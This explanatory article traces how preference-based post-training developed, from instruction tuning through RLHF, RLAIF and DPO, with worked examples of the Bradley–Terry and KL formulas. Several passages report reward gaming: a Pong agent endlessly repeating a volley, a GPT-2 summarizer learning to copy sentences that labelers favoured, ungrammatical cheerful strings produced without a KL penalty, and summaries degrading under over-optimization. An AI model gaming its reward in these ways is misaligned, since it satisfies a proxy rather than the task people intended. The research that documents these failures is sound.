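# From supervised instruction tuning to RLHF, RLAIF and DPO: how preference-based post-training of language models developed

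## Demonstrations, comparisons and the mathematics they need

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build it in two phases. During pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers users.

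Most of the history of post-training concerns four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces people's judgments with judgments from another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of preferences without reinforcement learning. Developers combine these methods freely, and all four use the same few ideas about probability.

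### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it samples a marker that ends the answer.

A model runs the same computation in training and in use, but on different input, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains. In training, the model receives the true preceding tokens of a document, and the update raises the log probability of the true next token. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model receives its own earlier output instead, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. Training on other people's finished text does not reproduce this situation.

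Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose that, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a model assigns 0.6 to "Paris", then 0.9 to a full stop, then 0.8 to ending there. The answer "Paris." has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. These products shrink quickly as answers get longer, and 200 tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Practitioners therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and it appears in almost every training formula in this field.

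Nothing in the objective favors answering a question. A question on a web page may be followed by an answer, but it may also be part of a list of exam questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives such lists as a reason why base models respond to questions with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes some examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The team chose the prompts to illustrate the behavior but did not select among the outputs. They also noted that GPT-3 does answer the code question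 about half the time.

The base model could already produce the answer, but it could also produce exam papers and much else. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the behavior in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." Users could get useful work from GPT-3 with carefully built prompts, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities that were hard to reach by prompting alone.

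### Two kinds of supervision

Developers can use two kinds of data to train a language model to answer a prompt instead of continuing its text. A demonstration is a prompt with a good answer. A comparison, or preference pair, is a prompt with two answers, the better one usually labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Training on demonstrations needs no new mathematics. The developer continues next-token training on prompts and answers, and the model becomes more likely to complete a question with an answer. The training signal is dense because every token of the written answer is a target, but the loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to each of those tokens. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability went to a harmless synonym or to a falsehood. Demonstrations also include no examples labelled as bad answers.

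A comparison carries far less information than a demonstration. It provides at most one bit for two whole answers and doesn't show which sentence made the difference. But it records a judgment of quality, and the answers can be the model's own, with the mistakes it actually makes. "Chosen" means only that an answer was preferred to the other one in the pair. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, or both right, and that a model can still learn from the label.

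The main reason for collecting comparisons is that judging tends to be easier than writing. A reader can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write either, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku in a fraction of the time that it takes to solve one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the term generation-verification gap for this and connect it to a wide conjecture in computer science, that for many problems a checker is simpler than a solver. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the intuition in terms of search: a writer has to look through a vast space of possible texts, and a judge does not. That paper tested the idea on creative writing, by having models pick the best of several drafts of their own. The picks were better than single drafts, the advantage grew with the number of drafts, and it was larger for a model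 of 8 billion parameters than for one of 4 billion. (These were models judging themselves, so the result bears more on AI feedback than on human labelers.)

Judging an answer is not always easier than writing one. Judging a factual answer generally requires knowing the fact, and someone who knows it could have written the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews an earlier evaluation that found no advantage for verifying over generating on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified. Its own experiments with invented facts did find a robust advantage for verifying, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. Judges may also disagree even when judging is easy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

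### From comparisons to scores

To learn from labels that noisy, one needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quality. Nearly all the work on language models takes its rule from the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton note, people have used since the 1950s to rate players and predict wins in board games and sports. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

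P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, 88% when it is 2 points higher, and 95% when it is 3 points higher. The probability never reaches 100%, which allows for a judge who sometimes picks the worse answer.

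Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores. As Lambert explains, scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −1 and −2, because a constant added to every score cancels. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 4 on its own does not mean "good".

Fitting the scores to data means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the next update strongly raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. A reward model is a network that computes such scores for new answers. DPO keeps the same loss but computes the score from the log probabilities of the model being trained.

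The 73% in the formula and the 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers measure different things, and the match is a coincidence. Two judges agree when both pick A or both pick B. If every pair had the same score difference and the judges chose independently, they would agree 73% of the time only if each picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of roughly 1.65.

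The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that one number per answer is enough. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Each rater is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. Swamy and colleagues accept that Bradley–Terry is not a reasonable assumption for data from many raters, which is the only kind available at scale, but they still use it for most of their paper, which is fairly typical of the field. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

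### Distance from the starting point

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If we treat a language model's answer as an action, the model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Preference training shifts those probabilities. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, most often the SFT model, as the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving too far from it. Swamy and colleagues remark that this penalty would be unnecessary if the comparisons covered every possible pair of answers, but real datasets cover very few of those pairs.

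"Too far" needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. Then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by its probability under the policy:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln( policy(y) / reference(y) )

Here is an invented case in which a prompt has just three possible answers.

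| | Reference model | Policy after light training | Policy after heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.085 | 0.60 |

For the lightly trained policy, the sum is 0.70 × ln(1.4) + 0.20 × ln(0.667) + 0.10 × ln(0.5), or 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, which is 0.085 after rounding. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative.

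The measure is not symmetric. With the reference model's probabilities as the weights, the heavily trained policy has a divergence of 1.28 instead of 0.60. RLHF uses the direction in the formula above, which penalizes a policy only lightly for dropping answers and so protects rather poorly against a loss of variety. Even a policy that gave A all the probability would have a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. The penalty is much larger for answers to which the reference model gave almost no probability, so it protects well against gibberish. If the policy put half its probability on a nonsense string that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, that string alone would add about 6.6.

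A real prompt has too many possible answers to list, so the trainer samples some from the policy, computes the log probability of each under both models, and averages the differences.

### Where the answers come from

Two pairs of terms describe the data, and people often confuse them. Answers are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if another model did, including an earlier version of the same model. Online training samples and labels new answers as it goes, while offline training uses a dataset completed beforehand. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies both distinctions to the usual practice with DPO. The feedback is offline because the team collects it before training. The data are off-policy because another model often wrote the answers, and because the model being trained keeps changing even if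 it wrote them itself.

Suppose a team samples two answers per prompt from its own SFT model on Monday, pays people to compare them, and then trains the model on that fixed dataset for a week. This is offline training. At the first update, the answers are on-policy in the strict sense because they came from the exact model being trained. By Friday the weights have changed, so the same answers are off-policy by that definition. Many practitioners would still call them on-policy, and the appendix *Definitions* in Lambert's book records this looser usage, which includes answers from the checkpoint at which preference training started. A public dataset of answers from other companies' models would be off-policy in either sense.

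Suppose the team fits a reward model to Monday's comparisons, and the policy then generates new answers at every step for the reward model to score. Researchers count this as online training, even though no human has judged any answers since Monday. Practitioners generally assume that on-policy comparisons work best, but Lambert describes the need for them as "not well documented".

### Who judges, and how the weights change

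The methods differ in who supplies the judgment and how it is used to change the model's weights. The judgment can come from people who write answers, people who compare them, or another model. Developers can then train the model by imitation, by reinforcement learning against a learned score, or with a loss computed directly on pairs of compared answers. RLAIF replaces the human judge with a model, while DPO replaces reinforcement learning with the direct loss. These changes are independent, so a developer can run DPO on comparisons made by an AI.

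Researchers applied RLHF to language models before instruction tuning had a name, even though supervised fine-tuning comes before preference training in a typical pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues recount that researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, in work published from 2017, and were applying it to text summarization with language models by 2019 and 2020. Supervised fine-tuning on single tasks was already routine by then. Tuning one model on many tasks phrased as instructions became known as instruction tuning only in 2021, with collections such as FLAN and T0.

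## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017–2020

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to define the reward. In an Atari game, the score usually works. But nobody has a formula for grading how well a robot scrambles an egg from its sensor readings, and an agent trained on a rough substitute may earn a high reward while doing the task badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a neural network to predict the reward from people's choices between short video clips of the agent.

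### Simulated robots and Atari games

The system ran three processes in parallel. The agent acted in a simulator and trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the reward that the network predicted. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. They could also call a tie or skip a pair that they couldn't judge. The network trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in a clip as the clip's score. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, the team assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

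Deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch and reward directly. The reward network supplied the rewards instead, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the score, whereas the labelers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

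The team also trained behaviors for which no score existed. A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. On the benchmark tasks, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of this work at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

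In one test with simulated labelers, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent was still playing badly. The reward network then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

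### From games to GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized CNN and Daily Mail news articles or Reddit posts.

Labelers hired through the data company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four options. The predicted chance that a labeler picks an output is e^r for that output divided by the sum of e^r over all four. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed, so it was hard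 to tell who was doing the job well.

For the two style tasks, labelers preferred continuations from models trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement.

Summarization used 60,000 labels and went less well. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, although it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked a rule that copied the first three sentences of the text even better.

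Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article usually remains true. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on the reference summaries. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and training made it copy more.

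Accuracy partly explains why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, but Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers were looking mainly for copied text, which is quick to check. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. So the reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which differed somewhat from the researchers'. The team was also collecting labels continuously during training, an approach the Pong result supported, and this made quality control so difficult that they noticed the problem too late. They planned to switch to collecting labels in large batches, so that they would have time to check each batch before training on it.

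### Reasons for leaving imitation

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) carried out that plan, again at OpenAI, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using GPT-3-style models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They worked mainly with Reddit posts, about two thirds of which concerned relationships. Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so the researchers had over 100,000 ready-made summaries for the models to imitate.

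The team had several reasons for not stopping at imitation. The likelihood loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. It also rewards the model for giving probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. This was a practical problem on Reddit, where people write summaries in a hurry. When labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, only 23% of the users' own summaries got a 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them got a 7 on 20% of its summaries, about what one would expect from a good imitation. Imitation also does not prepare a model to continue from its own mistakes. Some methods of choosing the output, such as searching for high-probability text, can improve quality but can also cause repetition.

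ROUGE, the standard automatic measure of summary quality, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. It was cheaper than human judgment, but it agreed with labelers only about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

### Better labels

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into managing the labelers. They paid them by the hour instead of by the comparison, explained their own choices during a paid training period, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading the post or comparing two summaries of it, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss.

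The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. On a subset where both summaries came from the same imitation model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margins of error. Over the data used to train the reward model, labelers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another, though these rates are not directly comparable with Ziegler and colleagues' figures for choices among four outputs.

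The remaining disagreement came largely from close calls. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from the dataset. Labelers split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, and voted 22 to 0 for one of two summaries of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model whose data covered the full range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the most disputed pairs did worst. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that filtering out low-confidence labels usually made the reward model less accurate.

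### The reward model

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues started from the imitation model and added an output layer that produces a single number. The network reads a post x and a summary y and computes a score r(x, y). For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a single pair, and its gradient shows how training works. Each comparison pushes the chosen summary's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force equal to 1 − σ(d), where d is the difference between the two scores. If the chosen summary is already 2 points ahead, the force is 0.12. If it is 2 points behind, the force is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

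The Bradley–Terry scale has no natural zero, so after training the team shifted the scores to make the reference summaries average 0.

The reward model could detect some small changes that altered a summary's meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

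### The penalized reward

The trained reward model then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the imitation model and writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards the summaries that score well. On its own, this goes wrong quickly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment with nothing to hold it back, and it produced strings of cheerful words with no grammar. Both teams therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

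R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, equals the KL divergence.

Suppose the policy writes two summaries of the same post, with β at 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs.

| | Score r | Log-ratio | Penalty (0.05 × log-ratio) | Penalized reward |
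|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2.0 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Summary B | 1.8 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The reward model scores A 0.2 points higher than B, but B gets the higher reward after the penalty is subtracted. A's log-ratio of 12 means that the policy is about 160,000 times as likely as the reference model to write A. For B, the factor is about 55. A's lead is too small to offset its larger penalty, though it would be enough if β were below 0.025.

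Training will therefore move probability from A to B, which lowers A's log-ratio and raises B's. It reaches its optimum when every possible summary of the post has the same reward after subtracting the log-ratio penalty. Ziegler and colleagues noted that the best policy has an exact formula, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β). DPO later took this formula as its starting point.

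According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. It is also meant to stop the policy from always giving the same answer, though a KL penalty in this direction only weakly penalizes lost variety. The final policies had a KL divergence of 18 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for the larger one, so the average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7 points, respectively.

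An accident in the earlier project shows how well the penalty preserves fluency. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the text labelers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed natural. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and didn't notice the problem until it had finished.

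### Results on Reddit and on news

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred each model's summaries to the Reddit users' own. The rate was 61% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback and 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did even better, and labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark for overall quality, roughly twice the share for the users' summaries.

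The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To separate length from quality, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which policy wrote each summary and the ratio of the lengths. With the lengths set equal, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's estimated win rate against the users' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. If this correction is roughly right, length explains only about a third of the model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

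The team then gave the Reddit models news articles to summarize, without any further training. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
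| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model summarized news nearly as well as a model trained on news, even though its summaries were much shorter. This suggests that it had learned something about summaries in general, not just summaries of Reddit posts.

Labelers again rated the first three sentences highest, so the researchers reviewed 143 comparisons between those sentences and the reference summaries. In 20 of them, labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the news site had written them for readers who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. Some of the preference for copied news in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment may have been reasonable too. On Reddit posts, however,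 the better-trained labelers rated copying the first three sentences poorly, although the earlier labelers had favored it.

### Costs and a missing comparison

The method required a lot of compute and labor for its time. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for a day, and labeling took thousands of hours of paid work. One way to avoid the compute for reinforcement learning is to sample many summaries from the imitation model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from this method and from PPO to be of similar quality. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the reward model, with reinforcement learning as one way to exploit it. With either method, summaries eventually got worse when optimized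 too heavily against the reward model.

The 61% and 43% figures do not show that comparisons are a better use of a labeler's time than demonstrations. The imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of careful, supervised judgment. A fair test would have required paying the same labelers to write summaries for the same number of hours, then training an imitation model on those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford it. They expected reward models to have the advantage on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time to write.

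## Supervised instruction tuning, 2021–2023

The imitation models in OpenAI's summarization project learned a single task. In 2021, several research groups began fine-tuning a model on dozens of tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, and found that large models could often follow instructions for tasks outside their training data.

### A single training step

Supervised fine-tuning starts by writing each example out as one text, with the prompt first and the answer second. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, describe a typical setup for chat data. Special tokens mark where each user message and each answer begins, and the loss covers only the answers:

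loss = −Σ m_t × log π(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here m_t is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens, so only the answer counts towards the loss. Practitioners call this masking. The probability of each answer token still depends on the prompt, but the model isn't trained to write prompts, which the user will supply. The answer usually ends with a marker that also counts towards the loss, so the model learns when to stop.

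Here is one update with invented numbers. The prompt is "Name a mammal." and the demonstrated answer is "Whale". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only five tokens could begin the answer.

| First token | Role | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | Demonstrated answer | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.28 |
| Dog | Another correct answer | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
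| Shark | Wrong answer | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Name | Start of another exercise | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.34 |
| List | Start of another exercise | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.18 |

The network computes a raw score for each token, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. A gradient step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the end marker has a probability of 0.20 after "Whale" and a comma has the rest, the same step raises the marker's probability to 0.55, so the probability of the complete answer rises from 0.02 to 0.15 and the loss falls from 3.9 to 1.9. Real updates are much smaller and act through weights that all the tokens share.

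Most of the probability that "Whale" gained came from "Name", so the update moves the model away from writing exercises and towards answering them. The update affects "Dog" and "Shark" identically, although only the dog is a mammal.

### Old datasets as instructions

Researchers in natural language processing already had hundreds of labeled datasets, many of them labeled by paid crowdworkers. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues reused the guidelines written for those workers as instructions for a model. Their collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 input-output pairs. The instructions define each task, list things to avoid and give good and bad examples.

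The team trained BART, a pre-trained language model, on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest. The model did 19% better on unseen tasks with the instructions than without them. With instructions, it also improved as the number of training tasks grew, while a model without them did not. It still fell far short of people, who answered more than 96% of a sample correctly after reading the same instructions.

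A test on unseen tasks means little if the training data includes nearly identical tasks. To avoid this, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters and held out one cluster at a time, with a separate training run for each. When they tested natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they excluded all inference datasets from training, along with the paraphrase datasets because they were too similar.

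The researchers wrote ten instruction templates per dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They then tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google base model to produce FLAN. With no solved examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. FLAN still beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 was given a few solved examples, which usually help a base model a great deal. These counts use whichever template did best on development data. Because GPT-3 had different pre-training, FLAN's own base model is a fairer comparison, and tuning improved on it for most datasets.

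FLAN outperformed its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks phrased as sentence completions. Next-token prediction already teaches a model to complete sentences, so instructions add little there. They did matter on other tasks. When Wei and colleagues trained the model without instructions, or with only the dataset's name before each input, it performed substantially worse on unseen tasks.

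Instruction tuning improved the performance of models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but worsened that of models with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

Instruction tuning also helped a smaller model, T0. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tuned the 11-billion-parameter model with four of twelve task types held out, and it improved on every held-out dataset. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets. T0 differs from FLAN in architecture and pre-training, and its prompts came from 36 contributors who were encouraged to vary their style, so comparing the two projects doesn't show which difference explains the smaller model's gains. Within T0's experiments, training on more prompts per dataset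 raised the typical score and made scores less sensitive to prompt wording.

Almost all of these tasks came from academic benchmarks, and many had one-word answers, while people who use a chatbot tend to ask for emails, plans and explanations. For its 2022 InstructGPT project, OpenAI paid labelers to write demonstrations for requests like these and compared the resulting models with FLAN and T0.

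### Models as authors of demonstrations

Writing open-ended demonstrations by hand is slow, so Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write them. They started with 175 tasks of their own. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight existing instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for more. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions. A filter discarded any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one, along with obviously broken examples. The process produced about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples.

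One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was correct in only 58%, and just 54% were valid in every part. Despite these errors, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data. Its score on 119 unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model tuned on human demonstrations scored 40.8.

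That jump was so large partly because untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have, which lowers an overlap score whatever the model knows. New knowledge can hardly explain the gain, since GPT-3 had written almost all of the training data itself.

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford had a stronger model write the demonstrations used to train a weaker one. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. Five of the student authors compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

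The result surprised the team, but they were cautious about it because the test was small. They also noticed that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For instance, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

### A thousand examples

By 2023, some instruction datasets contained millions of examples, including the one used in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., 2022). For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues used exactly 1,000. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and edited 50 from an academic collection. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant.

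The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data and had crowd workers compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 58% of those with Google's Bard, and 43% of those with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

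In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The first result is compatible with FLAN's, because Wei and colleagues improved performance by adding new kinds of tasks, while Zhou and colleagues added more examples of the same kind.

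A few examples could also have a large effect. LIMA was first trained on data that contained no conversations, and 45% of its replies in ten test conversations were rated excellent. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, the share rose to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues took these findings as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to people. They acknowledged that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could easily make LIMA give a poor answer, and that good training examples took a lot of effort to write.

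### The dispute over style and ability

Gudibande and colleagues reached a similar view of fine-tuning from much less encouraging results. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations people posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. They then measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions.

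| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the general conversations made both models less accurate, but training on a narrow dataset of about 6,000 questions and answers closed part of the gap with ChatGPT.

The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style very well, however. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same prompt contained a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation model. In one example, the imitation model explained a point about reinforcement learning with an overview,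 a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT would, but the content was entirely wrong.

These findings support the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches style, but they weaken LIMA's evidence for it. LIMA's main results rest on crowd workers' preferences, and Gudibande and colleagues showed that such workers can rate a model highly even as its factual accuracy falls. LIMA used a much larger base model and carefully chosen answers, so it may have avoided this problem, but preference ratings alone can't show whether it did.

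*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises the different objection that even if simple methods can make a model follow instructions to some degree, this does not show how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training.

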